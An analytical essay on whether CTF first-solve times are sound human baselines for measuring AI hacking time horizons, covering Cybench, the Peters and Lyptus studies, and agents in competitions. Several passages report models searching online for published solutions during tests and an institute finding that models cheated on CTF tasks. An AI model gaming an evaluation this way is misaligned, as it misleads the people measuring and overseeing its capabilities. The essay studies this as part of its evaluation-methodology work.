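Starting the clock at first access excludes the wait before a team opens a challenge but none of the delays after that. Suppose a player downloads five challenges at once to see what they involve, then solves them one after another, spending half an hour on each. The recorded times will be 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 minutes. If another player does the same work but downloads each challenge only when ready to start it, all five times will be 30 minutes.

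The recorded times also include breaks. Cyber Apocalypse lasted five days, and the time axis of Palisade's chart runs to 40 hours. A median near 40 hours must include meals, sleep and possibly a day of work. The number of people involved is also unknown, as it is for first-solve times.

These delays lengthen the median time more than the first-solve time. Among hundreds of capable teams, the fastest probably opened the challenge and worked straight through, while the median team took a typical number of breaks. For easy challenges, a participant median is therefore likely to overstate the working time.

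Medians also depend on the year. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the median solve in one annual competition came 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026. The challenges, the entrants, their preparation and their tools had all changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Combining medians from both years would mix two different scales.

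A practical obstacle is that only the organisers have the access logs. Hack The Box gave Palisade its logs, but Zhang and colleagues had only public information.

### What first-solve times do better

Despite their faults, first-solve times avoid several problems with timing hired professionals, including weaker motivation. A contractor who gets stuck has a financial reason to give up, while a strong CTF team has a ranking to defend and will often work through the night. Competitions are therefore better evidence of whether people can solve a task at all, and roughly how fast a motivated person could do it.

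The number of teams in a competition also helps. Among several hundred teams, someone will nearly always know cryptography, while an evaluator who hires three security professionals may find that none of them does. METR's contractors sometimes lacked the expertise their tasks required.

This makes the biggest difference for hard tasks, which hired people often fail to finish, leaving no solve time to record. The people in RAND's study, for example, almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which solved every one in under an hour. Those challenges would be useful for comparing AI systems, but the study could have supplied very few human times for them. Cybench has seven tasks with first-solve times above three hours, and a competing team found the flag in each. That is more direct evidence than METR or AISI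 has for most of its longest tasks.

Evaluators also don't have to pay for competition times, though they do have to reconstruct them. Older times already on record, such as those from SekaiCTF 2022, have become difficult to replace. *Cyborg evals* argues that an engineer who now works without AI is slower than one who had never relied on it, so a task that took eight hours in 2024 might take 20 today. It also cites a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. An evaluator who starts timing professionals now may struggle to find people who work the way professionals did before they relied on AI.

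A first-solve time is still not a good substitute for a professional's time on the same task. The table compares four ways of finding out how long a hacking task takes a person. The last row gives the likely error when each is used to estimate how long a typical security professional would need, working alone.

| | First-solve time | Participant median | Timed professional | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
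| Whose time | Fastest team of hundreds or thousands | Middle team among those that solved it, sometimes only within a top group | A few paid specialists | An imagined specialist |
| Clock | Release of the challenge, or start of the event, to first flag | First access to the files to flag | Start to finish of one person's attempt | None |
| Failures | Teams that fail hardly matter; unsolved challenges drop out | Drop out | Drop out in METR's method | No attempts needed |
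| Motivation | Strong: ranking, prizes, pride | Mixed, from casual to very strong | Hourly pay and bonuses, with some reason to quit early | Does not apply |
| Cost to the evaluator | Almost none | Low, if the organisers share their logs | Roughly $900 per successful time at METR's basic rate | Low |
| Hard tasks | Covered if one team succeeds | Covered, but by few teams | Few or no successes | Covered, but hard to check |
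| Likely error | Usually too short; can be too long if strong teams start late | Too long from breaks and parallel work; too short on hard tasks | Too short on long tasks; somewhat too long on very short ones | Either direction, often by a factor of two or more |

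## What changes when time horizons rest on first-solve times

If professionals need four times as long for hacking tasks as the fastest team in a competition, an agent that solves half of the tasks with one-hour first-solve times has a time horizon of one hour when measured by first-solve times and four hours when measured by professionals' times. This difference could matter a great deal for the July 2025 study by Peters, because every task in it longer than four minutes had either a first-solve time or an estimate that Peters made by comparison with one.

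### A six-minute horizon

Peters wanted to know whether hacking horizons grow like the software horizons METR had measured, and assembled 552 tasks from five sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human times | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 s to 30 s | Peters did some by hand and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 s to 4 min | Estimates with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 s to 10 min | Estimates with AI help, using easier Cybench tasks as references |
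| NYU CTF Dataset | 50 | 2 min to 6 h | Estimates with AI help, using Cybench tasks as references |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 min to 25 h | First-solve times |

CyBashBench, which Peters wrote for the study, and NL2Bash ask for short terminal commands. Both are easy enough that old models get some tasks right, which is necessary for fitting the curve. For most of the estimates, Peters set a few reference times, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 estimate times for more tasks, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and relied more on the AI as the tasks got longer. An AI-assisted review of the Cybench times left the vast majority unchanged.

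The study covered nine models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), with one attempt per task. Peters simply assigned GPT-2 and GPT-3 a zero on every CTF task. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every five months. For software tasks, METR found a horizon of about an hour and a doubling time of about seven months.

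### Fast teams or harder tasks

Peters suggests that much of the tenfold gap may come from the human times, since elite CTF teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. When a reader objected to these times, Peters replied that they were also the main reference for the other CTF estimates.

For this to explain the whole gap, professionals would have to take about ten times as long as the first-solve time. A ratio that large is possible. In the earlier lognormal example with 500 equal teams, the median team took 20 times as long as the fastest when σ was 1, and about four and a half times as long when σ was 0.5. But 362 of the 552 tasks were terminal commands whose times did not come from competitions, so correcting only the CTF times would probably lengthen the horizon by less than the factor applied to those times.

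The gap could also be real. Peters notes that hacking often requires long exploration with little feedback, and that one wrong step can ruin an attack. A programmer whose code fails usually gets an error message and can try again.

Tight limits on tool calls and broken tasks also shorten the horizon. Peters allowed agents 15 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) on InterCode-CTF tasks and 25 on NYU and Cybench tasks. The US and UK institutes had already found in 2024 that agents do significantly worse with 15 steps than with 100. Peters also found that some published benchmark tasks were impossible to solve.

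Other problems would lengthen the horizon. Many of the tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data, and Peters several times caught models searching the web for published solutions, then restricted their network access. Having only one attempt per task makes the horizon noisier but doesn't bias it in either direction. The small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Peters thinks luck is the most likely reason, especially as the study had few tasks longer than ten minutes.

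### From six minutes to three hours

Peters and Jack Payne then set out to extend the study, and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the successor in 2026. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The study kept Peters's five task sets and added two, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real software vulnerabilities. It also used a new dataset of 291 tasks with human time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate.

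Peters's doubling time of five months should be compared with the 9.8 months, which is nearly twice as long, because Peters's trend starts with GPT-2 in November 2019. The 5.7 months is closer to Peters's figure but covers a different period. Most of the disagreement between five and 9.8 months probably comes from the oldest models. Doubling every five months for the 67 months from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro would mean about 13 doublings. Counting back from six minutes, GPT-2's horizon would be about 0.03 seconds, shorter than any task in the study. The Decoder gives GPT-2's horizon in the Lyptus study as 30 seconds, roughly a thousand times longer. First-solve times have little to do with this difference, because GPT-2 could score only on terminal commands.

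Newer models account for some of the roughly 31-fold rise from six minutes to 3.1 hours, so better human times can't explain all of it. GPT-5.3 Codex came out about ten months after o3. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.4 over that period. METR reports that software horizons rose about sixfold in nine months, and at that rate the factor would be about 7. That leaves a factor of between 4 and 9 for everything else that changed. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing those models' horizons across the two studies would remove the effect of newer models.

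The token budget alone could account for most of the remainder. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, a factor of 3.4. Peters set a limit of 25 tool calls instead of limiting tokens, so the two studies' budgets can't be compared directly, but that is very few calls for a long challenge.

Part of the rise to 10.5 hours may come from giving the model a second attempt. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus used the larger budget only on tasks the model had already failed. An agent with a 29% chance of success per attempt has a 50% chance of at least one success in two independent attempts. On a curve as steep as the one in the worked example of a time horizon, this would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.7, even without the extra tokens.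 The real effect is probably smaller, because repeated attempts are far from independent. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Token budgets can also change the measured doubling time. AISI caps agents at 2.5 million tokens when it measures horizons, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It has found that recent models gain most from higher limits, so a low cap makes progress look slower.

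Opus 4.6 can also be used to check whether the gap between hacking and software horizons has closed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's software horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Its hacking horizon is 3.2 hours, so the gap could be anything from less than twofold to about twentyfold. The tenfold gap that Peters found in 2025 is therefore still possible, even with professionals helping to set the human times.

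### Where the professionals' times came from

Lyptus Research advertised for participants in *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offering up to $100 an hour or a volunteer role. It asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, with 30 or more for people whose skills were a strong match. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a conference talk about the work with Peters and Payne, Miller (2026) confirms that people, like the models, attempted tasks of increasing length.

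Ten people working 6 to 30 hours each would work 60 to 300 hours in total. If an average attempt took two hours, they would make 30 to 150 attempts, including failures, on a dataset of 291 tasks. Some tasks take only seconds, so the true number could be higher. But Lyptus could hardly have timed several professionals on every long task, and many of the human times are probably estimates that the timed attempts helped correct.

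Lyptus Research also promised to match tasks to participants' skills, from cryptography to reverse engineering. This makes the participants more like the specialists on a CTF team than randomly chosen security staff, so their times are presumably closer to first-solve times.

It is less clear whether the Cybench tasks kept their first-solve times. For the new study, Peters planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where those existed. The ranges in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* suggest that the times changed.

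| Task set | Human times, Peters 2025 | Human times, Lyptus 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 s to 30 s | 5 s to 5.6 min |
| NL2Bash | 4 s to 4 min | 9.5 s to 18.3 min |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 s to 10 min | 4.5 min to 41.3 min |
| NYU CTF Dataset | 2 min to 6 h | 35.4 min to 6.8 h |
| Cybench | 2 min to 25 h | 37.4 min to 6.3 h |

Peters estimated in 2025 that no InterCode-CTF task took more than 10 minutes, but the longest time for these tasks in Lyptus is 41.3 minutes. Lyptus used fewer tasks, which can narrow the range but can't raise its maximum, so at least one task's time must have been raised at least fourfold. Peters made the estimates by comparison with first-solve times, so the increase hints that the first-solve scale was too short for easy tasks. This is weak evidence, because the task with the longest time is the one most likely to have had an unusually large increase.

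Leaving tasks out could explain why Cybench's range no longer extends from 2 minutes to 25 hours. But no Cybench task has a first-solve time of 6.3 hours. The nearest are Flecks of Gold, at 6 hours 8 minutes, and Diffecient, at 7 hours 34 minutes. Unless the summary trimmed the ranges, at least one Cybench task must have a human time that differs from its first-solve time. That human time may not come from a professional's attempt, since Peters had already altered a few first-solve times in 2025.

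The direct test is to divide a professional's time by the first-solve time for the same task. First-solve times are public for all 40 Cybench tasks, and The Decoder reports that Lyptus put its data on GitHub and Hugging Face, so anyone can quickly calculate the ratio for any Cybench task that a professional finished.

### Converting a horizon from one scale to the other

Changing the human times changes the difficulty assigned to each task, and therefore the agent's time horizon, but not which tasks the agent solves.

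Suppose that professionals' times follow

$$\text{professional time} = k \times \text{FST}^{\,b}$$

and that an agent has a horizon of h on the first-solve scale. Its horizon on the professional scale is then k × h^b. If h starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, after m months the professional-scale horizon is

$$k\,(h_0\,2^{m/D})^b = k\,h_0^{\,b}\;2^{\,bm/D}$$

When b is 1, professionals take k times as long as the fastest team on every task, so every horizon is k times as long and the doubling time is still D. When b is above 1, professionals fall further behind the fastest team as tasks get harder. The doubling time is then D/b, so with b = 1.25 a doubling time of five months becomes four months.

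The table applies both kinds of conversion to a six-minute horizon that doubles every five months. In the last column, b is 1.25, and k is set so that professionals take 20 minutes on a task with a ten-minute first-solve time.

| Months from now | First-solve scale | Professionals four times slower throughout | b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 min | 24 min | 11 min |
| 5 | 12 min | 48 min | 25 min |
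| 10 | 24 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h |
| 20 | 1 h 36 min | 6 h 24 min | 5 h 38 min |

If professionals take k times as long as the first-solve times on every task, the horizon's growth rate stays the same, but every forecast date moves earlier by D × log₂(k) months, where D is the doubling time in months. Peters extrapolated that the six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. With a doubling time of exactly five months, it would reach 168 hours in about four and a half years. If k is 4, the agent would reach a week of professional work ten months before that.

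How well a trend fits the data doesn't help in choosing between these cases. Multiplying every logarithm of a horizon by 1.25 and adding a constant would leave the R² of Peters's trend line at 0.94 and the ranking of the models unchanged.

### Is b above or below one?

The main reason to expect b above 1 is that teams probably split the work on hard challenges more than on easy ones, while a professional works alone on both. Professionals may also lack the unusual knowledge that the hardest challenges require, while at least one team in a large competition has it.

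Other factors have the opposite effect. Strong teams often reach hard challenges late, which adds waiting time to those first-solve times. The number of capable teams also falls as challenges get harder. In the earlier lognormal example, the median team took 20 times as long as the fastest of 500, but only about four and a half times as long as the fastest of 10. If an easy task has a first-solve time of 6 minutes and 500 capable teams, and a hard one has a first-solve time of 6 hours and only 10 capable teams, the median capable team would need about 2 hours for the easy task and 27 hours for the hard one. The first-solve times differ by a factor of 60, but the medians differ by a factor of only about 13. This corresponds to a b of about 0.64, which would lengthen a five-month doubling time to almost eight months.

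The Lyptus ranges are also more consistent with b below 1. In all three CTF sets, the shortest time rose at least 18-fold, while the longest rose about fourfold for InterCode-CTF, hardly changed for the NYU tasks and fell for Cybench. If both studies had used the same tasks, this would mean that times rose most, proportionally, for the easy ones. But Lyptus left out many tasks, and dropping the easiest ones would produce much the same pattern. b = 1.25 is therefore an illustration of what could happen, not a best guess.

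Measuring b would take more data than measuring k. METR found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If luck also affects first-solve times as much as in the earlier lognormal example, data from twelve Cybench tasks with both kinds of time would determine the average ratio to within a factor of about 1.7, with 95% confidence, but leave b uncertain by almost 0.4 in either direction. Reducing that margin to 0.25, just enough to distinguish 1.25 from 1, would take about 28 tasks, or 70% of the benchmark. These estimates assume that all the scatter comes from luck in the two timings, but the true ratio surely also differs from task to task.

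A single formula may not fit the whole range of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest asking whether the number attached to each task means the same thing across all tasks. In Peters's study it did not, because the times for short tasks were based on one person typing commands and the times for long tasks were based on winning teams. A constant correction to the CTF times can therefore change the doubling time if other kinds of task supply the early part of the trend. If professionals took four times as long as the first-solve times, and the terminal-command times were right, GPT-2's horizon would stay where it is, while the newest models' horizons would gain up to two doublings. The trend would then have about 15 doublings in 67 months instead of 13, and the doubling time would fall from five months to a little under four and a half.

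### First-solve times in arguments about AI progress

The two scales are easy to confuse in conversation. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared AI forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI Timelines*, a published dialogue. She later commented that agents seemed able to do self-contained programming tasks that would take human experts multiple hours, and named Cybench among the benchmarks that showed this.

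Another commenter thought Cybench showed the opposite, arguing that in the institutes' o1 test the models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that takes people more than 40 minutes. A reply pointed out that 40 minutes was the fastest team's time. A typical competitor or security employee would probably take much longer.

The sceptic doubted that professionals would need multiple hours for tasks with first-solve times of 20 to 40 minutes, and had heard that real professionals are better than competitors because they have more important things to do. Someone else thought the median competitor was probably more capable than the median professional, as in competitive programming. Another comment compared CTFs to mathematics olympiads, where regular competitors know the common types of question and useful tricks for solving them. An expert who doesn't practise for competitions would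 lack this knowledge but could pick some of it up fairly quickly.

If "multiple hours" means at least two, the disagreement is about whether k is at least 3 for a 40-minute task and at least 6 for a 20-minute one. Nobody in the exchange had timings. A factor of 3 seems quite likely, because intermediate players in one small study took almost three times as long as experts on the CorpoFeed challenge, and the fastest of several hundred teams should beat an average expert. A factor of 6 is more doubtful. The failures above 40 minutes are therefore weak evidence against Cotra's claim, but the successes below 40 minutes don't establish it.

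The same ambiguity affects how researchers explain horizons to governments. Peters values horizon plots because a policymaker can understand the statement that models complete a six-minute offensive task half the time. Most listeners will probably imagine six minutes of an ordinary hacker's work. If ordinary professionals take four to ten times as long as the first solver, that task would take them 24 minutes to an hour.

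### Cybench in risk models

Some researchers also use Cybench to estimate the harm that AI-assisted attacks could do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates annual economic damage from the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does.

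They first estimated these factors for attackers with little or no AI. Nine security experts then judged, for one of the attack types, how the factors would change if attackers had AI with a given level of performance on Cybench and on BountyBench, another security benchmark. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and a simulation combined the results. In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of the time increased the total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

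A risk model of this type doesn't have to depend on first-solve times. An expert can read a Cybench task, see that it involves breaking a particular cipher, and judge how useful that skill would be to a criminal. The first-solve time matters if the expert uses it to estimate how capable the AI is. An expert who treats a 75-minute first-solve time as 75 minutes of ordinary professional work will probably underrate an AI that can solve the task, and so underestimate how much it would help an attacker.

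Murray and colleagues found that the estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. They also modelled the risk once AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Cybench's tasks include Robust CBC, which has a first-solve time of almost 25 hours. If professionals took four times as long, it would take them about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

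## First-solve times from competitions where players use AI

Cybench's first-solve times come from competitions held between autumn 2022 and March 2024. Only six of the 40 tasks predate ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, so some winning teams may have had help from a chatbot. That help probably made little difference to the longer times, because no model that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 could solve a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. In a 2026 competition, the first solve of a task may well have come from an agent working on its own.

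Agents change both parts of a first-solve time, the delay before a team starts a challenge and the working time after that. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), Kabir, who played for a top international team until the end of 2025, describes how easily a team can write a program that starts a separate copy of Claude on every challenge. No challenge then has to wait for a free player, and the working time is how long the model takes. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an entrant's account of the BSidesSF competition, describes teams whose software checked constantly for new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted any flag the agents found.

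Even one such team can change a first-solve time. In the earlier example of a 120-minute challenge with σ = 1, the fastest of 500 human teams needed about 6 minutes. If another team enters with an agent that needs 3 minutes, the first-solve time will usually be 3 minutes, while the median team's time will hardly change. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that registered agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags in its 2026 contest for company teams. But 17 of the top 25 teams had such an account, so agents could have had a much larger share of the first solves.

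### Solve times before and after

The clearest measurements come from *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which analysed six years of logs from the student contest picoCTF. The median first-solve time on hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2026, which is still far above the 2026 median, so some hard challenges must have taken much longer than 5 minutes. The top fifty teams in 2026 all solved every challenge, so they were separated only by speed.

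The logs don't record who used AI. Kearns and colleagues considered whether easier challenges, leaked flags or stronger entrants could explain the drop in first-solve times instead. Leaks usually show up as late clusters of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came from the strongest teams as soon as the competition opened. Their argument that the challenges were no easier is weaker, because it rests on their own assessment of difficulty. Still, an eightfold drop in one year is hard to explain without AI.

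Evidence from Hack The Box's practice machines is less convincing. These are simulated computers that players race to take over when the company releases them. Security Boulevard compared first-solve times for 423 machines released before and after ChatGPT.

| Difficulty | Median, March 2017 to November 2022 | Median, November 2022 to October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 min | 29 min | −47% |
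| Medium | 106 min | 73 min | −32% |
| Hard | 261 min | 191 min | −27% |
| Insane | 927 min | 303 min | −67% |

Across the whole period, times fell by about 16.5% a year. A steady decline at that rate, with no break in 2022, would cut them by a little over half between the midpoints of the two periods. Three of the four drops are smaller than that, so the table is poor evidence that ChatGPT shortened solve times. The drop shrinks from easy to hard machines and is large only for the "insane" ones, of which just 15 belong to the later period. This undercuts Security Boulevard's argument that the drop increases with difficulty, whereas growth in the number of players would have shortened times about equally at every level. The data also end before the release of the models that players credit with the biggest change.

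Comparing people and AI on identical challenges avoids the problem of changing difficulty. Hack The Box did this in November 2025, with separate AI and human fields. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the top 5% of AI teams solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as the top 5% of human teams, by median time. If the same ratio held for first solves, a challenge that takes the fastest human team two hours would take the fastest AI team about 29 minutes. This estimate is very uncertain because the top 5% of the AI field was only about six teams, and people supervised their agents. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

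### Fast on easy challenges, absent from hard ones

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025. Two were defensive contests, and the other five were lists of challenges.

| Competition | Field | Claude solved | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | 10,460 teams, mainly students | 32 of 41 | 297th |
| AI vs. Humans | 161 teams | 19 of 20 | 30th |
| PlaidCTF | Expert teams | 0 | Not ranked |
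| DEF CON qualifier | Expert teams | 0 | Not ranked |
| Airbnb | About 180 invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th |

In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days. An agent like this could shorten first-solve times for the easier challenges without affecting those for the hardest.

A mixture of human and AI first-solve times distorts the scale within a single competition. Suppose the fastest human teams need 10 minutes, 40 minutes, 2 hours 40 minutes and 10 hours 40 minutes for four challenges, each taking four times as long as the one before. If agents solve the first three in a quarter of the human time and fail the last, the recorded times are 2.5 minutes, 10 minutes, 40 minutes and 10 hours 40 minutes. The last challenge now appears to take 16 times as long as the third.

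By 2026, agents could solve much harder challenges. The fullest account is *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, July 2026), a University of Warwick study that combines published benchmarks, the researchers' own experience as players, public discussions and three interviews. In its timeline, players first used ChatGPT for short scripts. Cryptography was the first category that models could solve, because its challenges consist largely of readable text and code. Binary exploitation followed only once agents could operate debuggers and other tools themselves. In October 2025, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models at a single European competition. Players noticed a jump in January and February 2026, which Macaulay and colleagues attribute to models that could take in far more text at once.

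At DiceCTF 2026, a prominent international competition, teams with first solves on several medium-difficulty cryptography challenges openly credited their agents. Models solved nearly all the binary exploitation challenges in the qualifying round. Macaulay and colleagues also report an unusually steep drop in solve times in the opening minutes, but they give no times. That report and their statement that some first solves elsewhere were too fast for people are both impressions.

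Other 2026 results are easier to check. Include Security reports that 16 teams solved everything at BSidesSF, where only one had come close the year before, and that every challenge had at least 25 solves. It also reports that most solves came within minutes of release, but this is one entrant's recollection. But at the July finals of CODEGATE in South Korea, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*.

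In mid-2026, Macaulay and colleagues found that the challenges AI still failed to solve included advanced lattice-based cryptography, web flaws that depend on the timing of requests, and the hardest attacks on operating-system kernels. At the Insomni'hack competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the remaining three, one involved about eight gigabytes of data, one was a game on a physical console and one required tricking the organisers in person. Macaulay and colleagues call their findings a snapshot, and AI can probably solve more of these types of challenge now. They also found models unexpectedly good at attacking web browsers, a task people find very hard. This may be because so much research on browser attacks is public.

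### Old solutions or mixed times

An evaluator who wants solve times from humans working without AI can use old competitions, but players have published solutions to many of those challenges. A model may have seen the solutions in training or may find them online during the test. Either would make the model look more capable than it is.

Zhang and colleagues compared the release dates of their tasks with the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data end. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, so the 26 tasks from Glacier and HackTheBox were too new for it to have learned the solutions. In their first test, 28 of the 31 successes on the 11 easiest tasks were on HackTheBox challenges from March 2024, later than most of the models' cutoffs, so memorised solutions explain few of those early results. This comparison can't rule out memorisation for current models, because their training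 data extend well past March 2024.

Models can also search for solutions during a test, whatever their training cutoff. In 2025, Peters caught models looking for write-ups. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then searched its own test logs and confirmed four Cybench solves that relied on solutions found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file that agents could read. The solves that used online solutions accounted for at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. That barely changes an average, but a single copied flag on a long task could determine an agent's "most difficult task solved". In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that all the Anthropic and OpenAI models in an AISI study had cheated to some extent on CTF tasks. AISI's definition of cheating included searching online for solutions.

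Cutting off internet access stops the searching but also removes help that human players had. For instance, the winners on Diffecient could look up the published pair of colliding inputs.

Peters cites analyses in which leaked test data raised accuracy by up to about 14 percentage points on some tasks and hardly at all on others. An increase of 14 points would make an agent with a true success rate of 36% appear to reach 50%. On the curve from the worked example of a time horizon, that would make the agent's horizon about 1.4 times too long. Leaks could raise the success rate even more on a hard challenge with a complete published solution.

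New competitions avoid old write-ups but could introduce a larger error in the opposite direction. If picoCTF's hard challenges were equally difficult in 2025 and 2026, an agent that could solve half of them would have a horizon of about 40 minutes using the 2025 median first-solve time and 5 minutes using the 2026 median. That drop is three halvings, which would cancel about 17 months of progress at the Lyptus study's doubling time of 5.7 months. A benchmark that keeps adding new challenges with their recorded times could therefore show no growth in horizons while agents improve.

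### Keeping or replacing human times

Supervised events held in one room give the most trustworthy human times. Macaulay and colleagues describe a UK Cyber Team final where players used locked-down laptops and could not copy and paste. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, which organisers found by inspecting network traffic. These events have fewer teams, so the first solve tends to come later. In the 120-minute example, the fastest of 20 equal teams would need about 19 minutes instead of 6. Finalists are better than average, but bans on ordinary search engines, like the one at LakeCTF, would slow them down. For these reasons, the times would not be directly comparable with Cybench's, even though they would be human.

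Separate human and AI scoreboards can keep the field large and give times with and without AI for the same challenge, but people need a reason to enter the human division. KalmarCTF offered a human division without prizes, and Macaulay and colleagues warn that such divisions attract few players. Online organisers also can't easily check who is using AI. If each of 500 teams on a human scoreboard has a 1% chance of secretly using it, the chance that none does is under 1%. A few cheating teams would affect the median solver's time much less than the first-solve time.

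An easier option is to ask players to disclose their AI use. Security Boulevard proposes a box that players tick when AI helped with a solve, and the 2026 DEF CON qualifier let teams declare themselves "no-AI", "low-AI" or "human-led". An evaluator could then use the time of the first solve that a team declared unaided. This depends on teams being honest, and a team may not end up working the way it declared in advance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams meant to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it whole challenges once they were under pressure.

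Organisers can catch some dishonest teams by checking afterwards. RitzSec, an online competition that allowed limited AI use, banned about a hundred teams. Its organisers required write-ups from teams eligible for prizes, interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges and looked for invented flags, which people almost never submit. They treated fast solves only as a reason to investigate. This matters for first-solve times because removing every suspiciously fast solve would also remove the best human ones. These checks are a lot of work for organisers, who are often volunteers.

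RitzSec's organisers also wrote a few challenges that AI could not solve. Such challenges protect a competition for a while, but they would bias a benchmark. Challenges chosen because models fail them will have short human solve times and low AI success rates, so agents will look weaker than they are at hacking in general.

Evaluators can also avoid competitions by writing private challenges and timing hired people on them. Nobody can look up the solutions, and supervisors can enforce a ban on AI. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professionals with AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. A live network has no published answer key, but it keeps changing, so later models can't take exactly the same test. Private challenges can stay fixed, but each time from a successful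 human solve would cost roughly $900 at METR's basic rate, plus the cost of writing the challenges. To connect the professionals' times to Cybench's scale, an evaluator would also have to time some of them on Cybench tasks whose solutions they had not read.
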